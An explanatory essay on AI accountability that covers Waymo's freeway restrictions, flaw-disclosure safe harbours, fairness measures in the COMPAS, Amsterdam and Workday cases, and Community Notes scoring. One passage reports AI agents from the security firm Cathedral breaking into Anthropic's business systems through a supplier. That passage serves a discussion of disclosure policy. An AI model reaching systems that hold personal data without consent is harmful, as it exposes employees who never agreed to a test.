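Waymo calculated that, over more than 270 million miles up to June 2026, its driverless taxis had been in 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers. But in November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred it from the state's freeways. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, covers the events up to June. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* gives the November dates.

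| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What people knew and did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Drove past closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix six times | From 20 April Waymo's safety committee reviewed the events and restricted freeway driving until it had made changes |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | The committee restricted freeway driving again after meeting the next day |
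| June | | Waymo decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles and filed its report on 17 June |
| Late July | Gradually resumed freeway rides | |
| 5 November | Three cars entered roadworks on Route 101 | |
| 6 November | One car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 | A video of it spread widely online |
| 11 November | | The state restricted Waymo's permit, which became public on 17 November |

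Research from outside Waymo also supports its good average safety record. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

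An average can still hide a serious danger in a rare situation. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports that Waymo counted 841 fewer injury crashes than it would expect from human drivers. If that is an 82% reduction, human drivers would have had about 1,026 and Waymo's cars had about 185. Suppose, as an invented example, that 0.1% of the miles ran through roadworks, where Waymo's cars were ten times as dangerous as human drivers. On those miles, human drivers would have had about one injury crash and Waymo's cars about ten. Waymo's total would rise to about 195, and the overall reduction would still be 81%. Any other small share of the miles would have a similarly small effect on the total.

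Crash figures also omit dangers that have not yet led to a crash. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the November incidents, so a crash count would not include them. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, also cautions that an average over many years may not describe the version now on the road, because Waymo keeps changing its software and cars (quoted in Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

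The reported incidents reveal a particular fault and, more importantly, show that it came back after the company tried to fix it. They also show how a fault can affect many cars in a fleet. Of the 16 entries into roadworks in the table, 15 happened on just three days. Cars with the same software can all make the same mistake when they meet the same cones, whereas human drivers tend to make separate mistakes.

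Nobody has published how many roadworks the cars passed correctly or how often human drivers enter closed lanes by mistake, so the incidents cannot be converted into a rate. Waymo called them "largely isolated incidents". A state spokesman told KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* that the hazard was that cars repeatedly entered places where construction workers were present, an argument that did not depend on a comparison with human drivers. Unlike passengers, who can choose whether to ride with Waymo, road crews cannot choose which cars pass them, and the cars' average safety across all driving offers crews little protection if the cars are worst at recognising roadworks.

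The ban could lead to more deaths if people make the same freeway journeys with human drivers and those drivers crash more often. The 82% figure is not enough to tell whether it will, because it combines all kinds of road and Waymo has offered freeway rides in California only since November 2025. The restriction is fairly narrow. Waymo still provides more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets, and can return to California's freeways once it shows that its cars reliably detect roadworks and emergency vehicles. The company also suspended its driverless freeway rides in other states, where the order does not apply.

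### May outsiders look for flaws?

American law requires Waymo to report a safety defect to the federal regulator, so the public can read its account of what happened. Chatbot developers have no equally settled system for reporting flaws, and researchers who look for flaws may take a legal risk. A company's terms of use may forbid tests that reveal dangerous behaviour, and the company can close a researcher's account or sue. In 2022, American federal prosecutors adopted a policy of not charging people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. The policy also refers to security flaws, so researchers who study a chatbot's flattery or bias may be less sure that it protects them.

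Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, propose three changes, modelled largely on software security:

1. Researchers should use a standard report that helps a company reproduce a flaw and judge its seriousness, and should follow agreed rules of conduct.
2. Companies should run disclosure programmes that cover a wide range of flaws, with a "safe harbour", a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules.
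3. A shared system should pass each report to everyone the flaw may affect.

The last proposal matters because a flaw in one model often appears in others. If a researcher reports the flaw to only one company, users of its competitors' models may remain exposed. Telling everybody at once may help people misuse the flaw before any company has fixed it. A coordinator could warn all the developers first and agree on a publication date.

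With a safe harbour, companies would have to sort through more reports, many of them mistaken, and an attacker could pretend to be a researcher. Clear rules of conduct reduce the second problem by denying protection to anyone who copies more data than a test requires or demands money for silence. But a company that writes the rules alone could exclude the tests it would find most embarrassing.

An intrusion in October 2026 shows what a safe harbour might leave out. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral, a security startup, announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours, and that Anthropic confirmed limited access. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) lists meeting notes, pay details and internal messages among the material involved. Anthropic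 said that Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, Anthropic's source code or its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed off the access the same day.

A safe harbour like the one Longpre and colleagues propose might not have protected Cathedral. They are mainly concerned with flaws in AI systems, which researchers can often study by using the product. Cathedral entered business systems that held the personal information of employees, who had probably not agreed to take part in a test. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the agents got in through another company's software. A company that invites researchers to test its own systems cannot necessarily give permission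 on behalf of its suppliers.

On the other hand, a real attacker would not have asked for permission, and Anthropic learned of a weakness it could then fix. Because Cathedral sells security, it had a commercial reason to stress how quickly its agents got in, while Anthropic, which depends on its customers' trust, had a commercial reason to stress what they had not reached. An independent coordinator with access to both companies' records could have judged how far the agents got and whether Cathedral took more data than it needed to prove they could get in.

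## Fairness: choosing a measure and deciding who chooses it

A system can stay within an agreed limit on harm while one group suffers most of the harm. Most people would call that unfair, but they use the word in at least three senses.

Group fairness compares statistics between groups, such as the shares of women and men who pass a hiring screen. Individual fairness requires similar treatment for similar people. The retailer's screen failed this test even if its date error affected men and women equally, because two applicants with the same career could get different scores if they typed a date differently. Procedural fairness concerns how a decision is made: whether the same rule applies to everyone, whether that rule uses relevant information, and whether people can get reasons and have mistakes corrected.

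Individual fairness requires somebody to decide who counts as similar, so it is more controversial than it sounds. Recruiters could reasonably disagree about whether an applicant with a five-year career break resembles one without. Group measures largely avoid that problem and are easy to calculate, so most research on algorithmic fairness relies on them. However, there are several group measures, and the same system can be fair by one and unfair by another.

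### One screen, four measures

Suppose 1,000 people from Group A and 1,000 from Group B apply for jobs. Of these, 500 people from Group A and 250 from Group B are qualified. The screen selects 400 people from Group A, 300 of them qualified, and 200 from Group B, 150 of them qualified.

TP (true positives) is the number of qualified people selected, and FP (false positives) is the number of unqualified people selected. FN (false negatives) is the number of qualified people rejected, and TN (true negatives) is the number of unqualified people rejected.

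| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate: the share of the group selected | (TP + FP) / whole group | 40% | 20% |
| Precision: the share of those selected who are qualified | TP / (TP + FP) | 75% | 75% |
| True positive rate: the share of qualified people selected | TP / (TP + FN) | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate: the share of unqualified people selected | FP / (FP + TN) | 20% | 6.7% |

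The false negative rate is the share of qualified people rejected, which is 40% in both groups.

The retailer can defend this screen on the grounds that qualified applicants have the same chance of passing in either group and recruiters can trust a selection equally in both. Applicants from Group B can object, just as accurately, that the impact ratio is 0.5, far below the four-fifths threshold, and that an unqualified applicant from Group A is three times as likely to pass as one from Group B.

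### The dispute over COMPAS

Researchers began to study such conflicts closely after a dispute over COMPAS, the commercial risk score that the judge considered when sentencing Eric Loomis. COMPAS estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, so a false positive here is a defendant wrongly flagged as likely to reoffend, not an applicant wrongly offered a job interview.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the following two years. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

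Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the score was fair because it was equally precise for Black and white defendants, a property called predictive parity. ProPublica's own figures roughly support the claim of equal precision. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. ProPublica responded that this was the view of Northpointe's customers, mainly judges, and that the score looked very different to people it had wrongly marked as future criminals. A judge needs to know how likely someone with a high score is to reoffend, but a defendant who will not reoffend has more reason to care about the chance of getting a high score.

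### Why the measures conflict

Both sides had their figures broadly right, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why. Let p be a group's base rate, which is the share of its members who are qualified or, for COMPAS, who will reoffend. The argument takes three steps for a group of N people:

1. The number of true positives is TP = N × p × TPR, where TPR is the true positive rate.
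2. By the definition of precision (PPV), the number of false positives is FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV.
3. Dividing FP by the N(1 − p) people who are truly negative gives the false positive rate:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

For the hiring screen, this gives false positive rates of 1 × ⅓ × 0.6 = 20% in Group A and ⅓ × ⅓ × 0.6 = 6.7% in Group B. If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the screen selects no unqualified people or no qualified ones.

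In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had had the same precision and true positive rate for white defendants as it had for Black defendants, the formula shows that its false positive rate for white defendants would have been about 27%, far below the 45% for Black defendants. So Northpointe could not have equalised both error rates without giving up equal precision.

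Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people with a score of 30%, about 30% turn out to be positive, in each group separately.
- Balance for the positive class: people who are truly positive have the same average score in both groups.
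- Balance for the negative class: people who are truly negative have the same average score in both groups.

Let y be the average score of the positive people and x that of the negative people. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so py + (1 − p)x = p, which rearranges to

x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y)

Two groups with different base rates can share the same x and y only if y = 1 and x = 0, meaning the score is always right. For instance, if qualified applicants to the retailer averaged 0.7 in both groups, unqualified ones would average 0.3 in Group A and 0.1 in Group B. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. The result applies to predictions made by people as well as by software.

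Equal selection rates conflict with equal error rates for a simpler reason. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, their selection rates differ by

(p_A − p_B) × (TPR − FPR)

This is zero only if the base rates are equal or the screen selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which would make it no better than random selection at identifying qualified people. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) reaches the same conclusion.

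### What the results assume

The proofs take the recorded outcomes as given. ProPublica counted a person as reoffending if the police arrested them again, and police may arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct. A score could then predict arrests with equal precision for both groups while predicting crimes unequally, and part of the difference in base rates would come from policing. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had also made a data-processing mistake, which inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake affected precision but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates central to ProPublica's case.

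The proofs also assume that people's behaviour is fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) lets people respond to incentives, as taxpayers do when they decide whether to comply. An authority could equalise the error rates of its screening across groups, then adjust each group's penalties until both complied at the same rate. The groups would then have equal base rates, which removes the conflict between precision and error rates. But the authority may have to fine one group more than the other for the same finding, which many would consider more unfair than the disparity it removed.

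### Correcting a model before, during and after training

Engineers can intervene at three points. The first is before training, when they can change the data or give some records more weight. A common method is to choose weights that make group membership and qualification statistically independent. In the hiring example, each qualified applicant would count 1.5 times in Group B and 0.75 times in Group A, while each unqualified applicant would count 0.83 times in Group B and 1.25 times in Group A. In the weighted data, 37.5% of each group is qualified, so clues about group membership are less useful for predicting who is qualified.

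During training, engineers can add a penalty for unequal results, although like any training objective it guarantees nothing.

After training, they can alter the model's decisions without changing the model. Penn and Patty use a method developed by Hardt, Price and Srebro that equalises error rates by changing some decisions at random. On the hiring screen, the retailer could select 15% of Group B at random, reject another 10% at random and keep the model's decisions for the remaining 75%. Group B's true positive rate would stay at 60% and its false positive rate would rise from 6.7% to 20%, matching Group A on both.

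That correction has drawbacks. The screen would still select 150 qualified people from Group B, but it would also select 150 unqualified people instead of 50. Precision for Group B would fall to 50%, giving recruiters reason to distrust applicants from that group. The impact ratio would improve, but only to 0.75. The retailer would also have to treat applicants differently according to their group, which may itself be unlawful.

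Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, explain why corrections so often move unfairness around. They consider predictions of a yes-or-no outcome that are calibrated for the population as a whole, and prove that

imbalance + miscalibration = MSE × [P(G | Y = 1) − P(G | Y = 0)]

The left side is a weighted sum of the model's departures from the three conditions that Kleinberg and colleagues set. MSE is the model's mean squared error, and the bracket is the difference between group G's share of the positive people and its share of the negative people. The total therefore rises when a correction reduces accuracy and falls when the model becomes more accurate. A correction that leaves accuracy unchanged can only exchange one kind of unfairness for another. Because unfairness to one group can cancel out unfairness to the other, a total of zero does not prove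 that a model is fair.

### Choosing among equally accurate models

The retailer does not have to accept the first model it trains. Training usually involves random steps, so engineers who repeat it can get models that are equally accurate overall but make different predictions about particular people. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that, with some effort, a developer can almost certainly find a model that is as accurate as the first and has less unequal results, although finding the least unequal one is difficult.

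Suppose a retrained screen also selects 600 people, 450 of them qualified, but takes 370 from Group A and 230 from Group B. The impact ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.62, and the retailer gets just as many qualified people. Improving this measure still worsens another. If 275 of those selected from Group A and 175 from Group B are qualified, the true positive rates, which used to be equal, are now 55% and 70%. In that case, 25 qualified people in Group A also lose their places to 25 in Group B. But nobody had a right to those places merely because the first training run happened to select them, so the retailer would struggle to justify keeping the model with the lower impact ratio.

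A developer could search for a less discriminatory model indefinitely. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping when the expected improvement from one more model is no longer worth the cost of training it, and gives a statistical method for showing a court that this point has been reached. In tests on credit and housing data, after about 60 models, and sometimes fewer than 10, each new model brought improvements of only hundredths of a percent. Retraining is therefore a modest burden, but its benefits are limited, and larger improvements may require different data or a different target.

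The search matters in practice because of American law. A practice has disparate impact if it disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to, and courts usually look at the difference in selection rates. If a firm justifies the practice as a business need, the plaintiff can still win by pointing to a "less discriminatory alternative". *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) describes this as an alternative that serves the firm's goals equally well. Plaintiffs are poorly placed to find one because, as *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) notes, straightforward methods need the trained model or much of its training data, which the firm holds.

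Lenders are under more pressure to do the search themselves. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers in American finance. Every interviewee at a regulated lender described a unit responsible for fair lending. Some lenders sort possible inputs into green, yellow and red lists, and ban the red ones as stand-ins for race or another protected characteristic. Interviewees gave much of the credit to supervision, under which government examiners routinely inspect lenders without waiting for a complaint. But the tests vary widely between firms, and the law does not cover companies that only sell credit scores. The regime is also weakening. Since the interviews, the federal consumer finance regulator has removed liability for disparate impact from its main lending regulation, though not from the statute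 behind it.

### Asking people which measure they want

Some fairness measures matter more than others in a given setting, for moral rather than statistical reasons. People facing a penalty are harmed most by false positives, and qualified applicants by false negatives. Chouldechova finds equal selection rates hard to justify for predicting reoffending but well suited to employment or university admissions.

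Researchers have tried giving the choice to non-specialists. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee and colleagues worked with 412 Food Rescue, an American charity that passes on donated food. Donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations compared pairs of possible recipients with different features, such as distance and local poverty. The researchers built a model of each participant's preferences and used the models to cast votes on the participants' behalf for where each donation should go. Participants thought the process was fairer, and the resulting rule distributed food more fairly. But everyone involved wanted the charity to succeed, which makes agreement easier than it would be between a lender and the people it turns down.

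Lay people may also prefer a measure that experts reject. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) found that equal selection rates came closest to participants' idea of fairness in two settings, including predicting reoffending. This held even when the researchers explained the alternatives.

More recent work adds negotiation. In *EARN Fairness*, Luo and colleagues (2024) explained several fairness measures to 18 people without expertise in AI, asked each which they preferred for a credit-rating system, and then had them discuss the choice in teams. The teams reached agreement. No real loans depended on the answer, so the study is better evidence that ordinary people can understand the choice than that people with opposed interests can agree on one. In all three studies, the researchers had already decided to use an algorithm, and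 participants chose only how it should work.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When somebody applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether to refer the application to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit the applicant's home. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model intended to take over that decision, flag fewer people and find a higher proportion of applications with real errors. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, obtained the model and its results, and published an investigation in 2025 with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

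Amsterdam designed Smart Check with unusual care. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the system used 15 characteristics, including applicants' assets and previous claims, and left out sex, nationality and age. Engineers chose a type of model whose reasoning people can follow. But they trained it on 3,400 past investigations, so it could learn any prejudice that had influenced the investigators.

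Officials chose "false positive share" as their fairness measure because they wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in the group. The figures for the original model appear in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Group at a disadvantage |
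|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate: wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate: wrongly flagged, out of all those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

On the last measure, the model was biased against Dutch applicants. The city rejected that measure because it thought the measure had more to do with the efficiency of predictions than with the effect on vulnerable groups.

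Even the measures that point the same way have different consequences. The figures imply that the city's staff had judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in this data, and 47% of the Dutch ones, to be worth investigating. If engineers had brought the false positive share to 14% in both groups, the model would have met the city's standard exactly but still flagged about 35% of non-Dutch applicants whose papers were in order, compared with 26% of such Dutch applicants. An applicant who had done nothing wrong would probably care more about these rates than about the false positive share.

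#### The council's objection

In autumn 2021 officials presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee of welfare recipients and their advocates. The council's criticism led the city to use fewer characteristics and to drop age. But the members still opposed Smart Check altogether, and in March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. Since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, they considered it disproportionate to run an algorithm on everyone.

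The city carried on, with approval from its own data protection bodies and the consulting firm Deloitte. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because its members were too afraid of another scandal. They had reason to be afraid, because the Dutch government's earlier use of an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud had led to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents. The elected city council had even less influence than the recipients. Its members learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start, and officials did not ask them to vote.

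#### Correction and pilot

In the first test, in May 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Engineers reweighted the training data to correct this. Among applications worth investigating, they gave non-Western applicants less weight and Western applicants more, and they did the reverse among applications that were in order. The difference in false positive share between the two groups then almost disappeared.

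They corrected for nationality alone. Lighthouse Reports found that the difference in false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially, as expected from the mathematics. The model also became less fair to full-time parents, a group the city had not checked. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model that treated migrants fairly overall might still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) formalizes a version of that worry by proving that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify a model as fair.

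The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Its register of algorithms lists the pilot as running from April to July 2023, while Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. Bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with Smart Check now wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was barely better at finding applications that deserved investigation.

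Part of the failure had a technical explanation. Staff had marked more than half of the training cases as worth investigating, but caseworkers normally referred only about 7% of applicants, so the threshold for flagging was probably too low, and the city could have raised it. Nobody has fully explained why the bias reversed. Chance may have contributed to the gaps because there were so few applications, but the small number would also have made it hard for the city to show that a revised model was fair.

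#### The decision to stop

De Koning and others wanted about another year of testing, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm that showed "enormous bias". The project had cost the city an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, who were also biased. The city had tested their decisions during development and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often, the same pattern as in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, thinks returning to the old process avoids the problem. He has a point, since the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. But Smart Check was about as biased as the caseworkers and hardly better at finding errors, so the city had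 little reason to adopt it.

The bias tests supplied the evidence that ended the pilot, and without them the city might have kept a system that looked fair only on paper. The welfare recipients had reached the same conclusion 20 months earlier because they doubted that the city should be predicting which applicants deserved suspicion, an objection that no choice of measure could have answered. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old system also discriminated. She and other advocates wanted the city to address the constant demand for paperwork and benefits that lagged behind the cost of living. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

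### Mobley v. Workday

The Participation Council could only advise, but affected people can force an operator to answer them by suing. In the most closely watched attempt, Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its software, which screens applicants for many employers, discriminated by race, age and disability.

The first obstacle was that Workday had never been his prospective employer. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the federal court in San Francisco rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court accepted that Workday could be the employers' "agent", because they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. Such a ruling would let people like the retailer's applicants bring claims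 against the vendor of the screening tool.

The second obstacle was that one person's rejections reveal little about a system. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a nationwide age claim. Mobley had to meet only a low standard at that stage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Wiggins Childs' *Federal court authorizes notice in lawsuit challenging AI hiring software* (2026), a statement by lawyers for the applicants, lists 7 March 2026 as the deadline to join.

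Workday then tried to remove the claims under California law, because many of the applicants neither lived in California nor sought jobs there. In June 2026 the court let those claims proceed. *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast for employers from the law firm Duane Morris, reports that the applicants had alleged that Workday designed, trained and ran its screening tools from its California headquarters. The court also allowed a disability claim by an applicant with asthma and a history of cancer. That claim rests on the theory that software can infer illness from signs such as gaps in employment, even if it is given no information about a disability. The court dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants because it went beyond the changes the court had permitted.

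None of these rulings decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. More than three years after Mobley sued, the applicants have mainly won the right to try to prove that they do. Lending examiners can raise a concern before anyone has been turned down, whereas job applicants have to be rejected first and then pay for a long case. But lending examiners have no power over hiring software, and New York's audit law puts its duties on employers rather than vendors. If the applicants win on the agency argument, companies that sell hiring screens will be liable to people who were never their customers.

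## Software controls run by communities

The applicants suing Workday can ask a court to order changes to its software, but they cannot make the changes themselves. Some operators, however, give outsiders partial control over their software. Volunteers on X decide which corrections appear beneath misleading posts, and volunteer editors on Wikipedia decide when a program may undo an edit. Software then applies the community's judgement to far more cases than people could handle individually. How much power the community has depends on who writes the rule, who applies it and who can veto the result.

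### How Community Notes scores a note

Twitter, now X, launched Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Other users see a note only if its score is high enough.

If a simple majority decided, the larger political camp could publish whatever it liked. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe how the company's researchers tried to prevent this. Their software predicts each rating as

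predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

The terms have the following meanings:

- μ is the baseline, or how favourable ratings are in general.
- iᵤ is the rater's leniency.
- iₙ is the note's helpfulness, the score that decides whether the public sees it.
- fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive if the two match and negative if they clash.

The software estimates viewpoints from past ratings, without being given anyone's politics. It chooses the values that best reproduce those ratings, so people who tend to rate alike end up with similar viewpoints. It also penalises large values of the first three terms five times as heavily as large viewpoint values. As a result, it attributes praise to a shared viewpoint where it can, and only the rest to the note itself.

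Suppose the baseline is 0.4, no rater is especially lenient or strict, and viewpoints are −1 for left-leaning raters and +1 for right-leaning ones. The same 90 left-leaning and 10 right-leaning people rate two notes.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | 90 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Overall approval | 90% | 90% |
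| Note's viewpoint | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note's helpfulness | 0.1 | 0.5 |

For Note A, the formula predicts 0.4 + 0.1 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 from the left and 0.4 + 0.1 + (1 × −0.5) = 0 from the right, which matches the ratings. For Note B, it predicts 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 from both sides. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), a note is now published if its helpfulness is at least 0.40, the same threshold as in 2022, its viewpoint is smaller than 0.5 in either direction, and it passes some further checks. Note B meets both thresholds, while Note A meets neither.

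These figures leave out the effect of the penalties, which hold back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte shows that the score is approximately

iₙ = r × k / (k + 8.97)

where k is the number of ratings and r is the average support per rating, after subtracting the baseline, leniency and viewpoint. It is as if every note started with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. Note B, with r = 0.5, scores 0.46 after 100 ratings but only 0.35 after 20, and needs 36 to reach the threshold.

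Under the formula, even an approving rating could also remove a note from public view. If the 37th rater of Note B is lenient by 0.3 and finds the note helpful, that rating adds only 1 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.3 of support, which lowers the average enough to bring the score down to 0.398. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its support is at least as strong as that of several notes X has already published. In a replay of X's data, this rule published almost 36,000 extra notes, and raters judged them about as good as the notes that only X's system published. X has also added a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

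X writes and runs the scoring formula, volunteers supply the ratings, and either political camp can in effect veto a note. X also publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can rerun the scoring, which they could not do with the code for X's main feed.

### Effects on sharing, and the notes nobody sees

X and Meta do not automatically reduce the reach of posts with notes, according to *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025). Any effect must come from readers deciding not to share the posts or their authors deleting them. In Twitter's own randomised test, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or repost the posts. Later studies that Laprevotte cites found that reposts fell by 45–62%.

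*Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) points out, however, that researchers who found a 61% reduction in one study found no effect on engagement in another. The two results are compatible because the study that found no effect covered the introduction of the whole programme, including the many misleading posts that received a note late or never.

Delay greatly weakens the effect of Community Notes. In *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025) found that notes took an average of 26 hours to become visible during the programme's first four years. An earlier study they cite put the average at 15 hours, by which time a post had typically reached 80% of its audience. If a note halved sharing from then on, it would prevent only about a tenth of the post's total sharing. Faster rating would solve only part of the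 problem, because notes also take time to be written. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours before anyone wrote a note and another 7.2 before it received a verdict.

Mohammadi and colleagues found that only 8.3% of notes became visible, and that 13.55% of the posts with at least one proposed note ever displayed one. Contributors wrote 90 notes on a 2023 post by Donald Trump containing his police mugshot, and none had become public when the researchers wrote their paper. Some proposed notes should stay hidden, including many that merely argue that a post needs no note. But the researchers also cite a report that 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 American election stayed hidden. A note appears only if opponents agree on it, so people who reject every correction of their own side can block an accurate one.

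Organised groups can exploit this. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note on one of the channel owner's posts as unhelpful. The note had been public but lost that status after about a day. The timing suggests that the campaign worked, although other raters could have caused the change.

An unapproved note can also do harm. In October 2025, one such draft wrongly claimed that a television clip of a protest in Boston was from 2017. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that screenshots of the note spread anyway and led to a post by Senator Ted Cruz, since deleted.

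### Meta's version

In 2025 Meta ended its professional fact-checking programme in the United States and introduced Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It began testing them in 16 Latin American countries in September 2026 and may replace fact-checkers there too, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). Meta's *Community Notes PAO* explains that the company still removes misinformation likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm.

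Meta announced that Community Notes had more than 1.4 million contributors and 50,000 notes, and that over 200 million Americans had seen a note in July. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, calculates that this is 0.036 published notes per contributor, or about one for every 28. None of these figures measures how many misleading posts had no note. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, reports that notes on Instagram covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. That website's choice of posts may be unrepresentative, but Meta has not released the data needed to check. According to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), outsiders cannot verify participation on Meta or TikTok as they can on X.

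*Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, by the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, found that notes could improve public debate if they were fast, numerous and safe from manipulation, but could be dangerous under repressive governments and during conflicts. The Board has since urged Meta to keep professional fact-checking alongside notes. Meta must consider this advice but does not have to follow it, and neither the Board nor the contributors can veto the expansion.

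### When AI writes the notes

X has allowed AI programs to propose Community Notes since September 2025, though human raters still decide which notes appear. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that these programs wrote 13.9% of the notes shown to the public up to March 2026. Eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% in the first three weeks of May, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. By June, X's own program, the Community Writer, was producing 52% by itself, according to its developers in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

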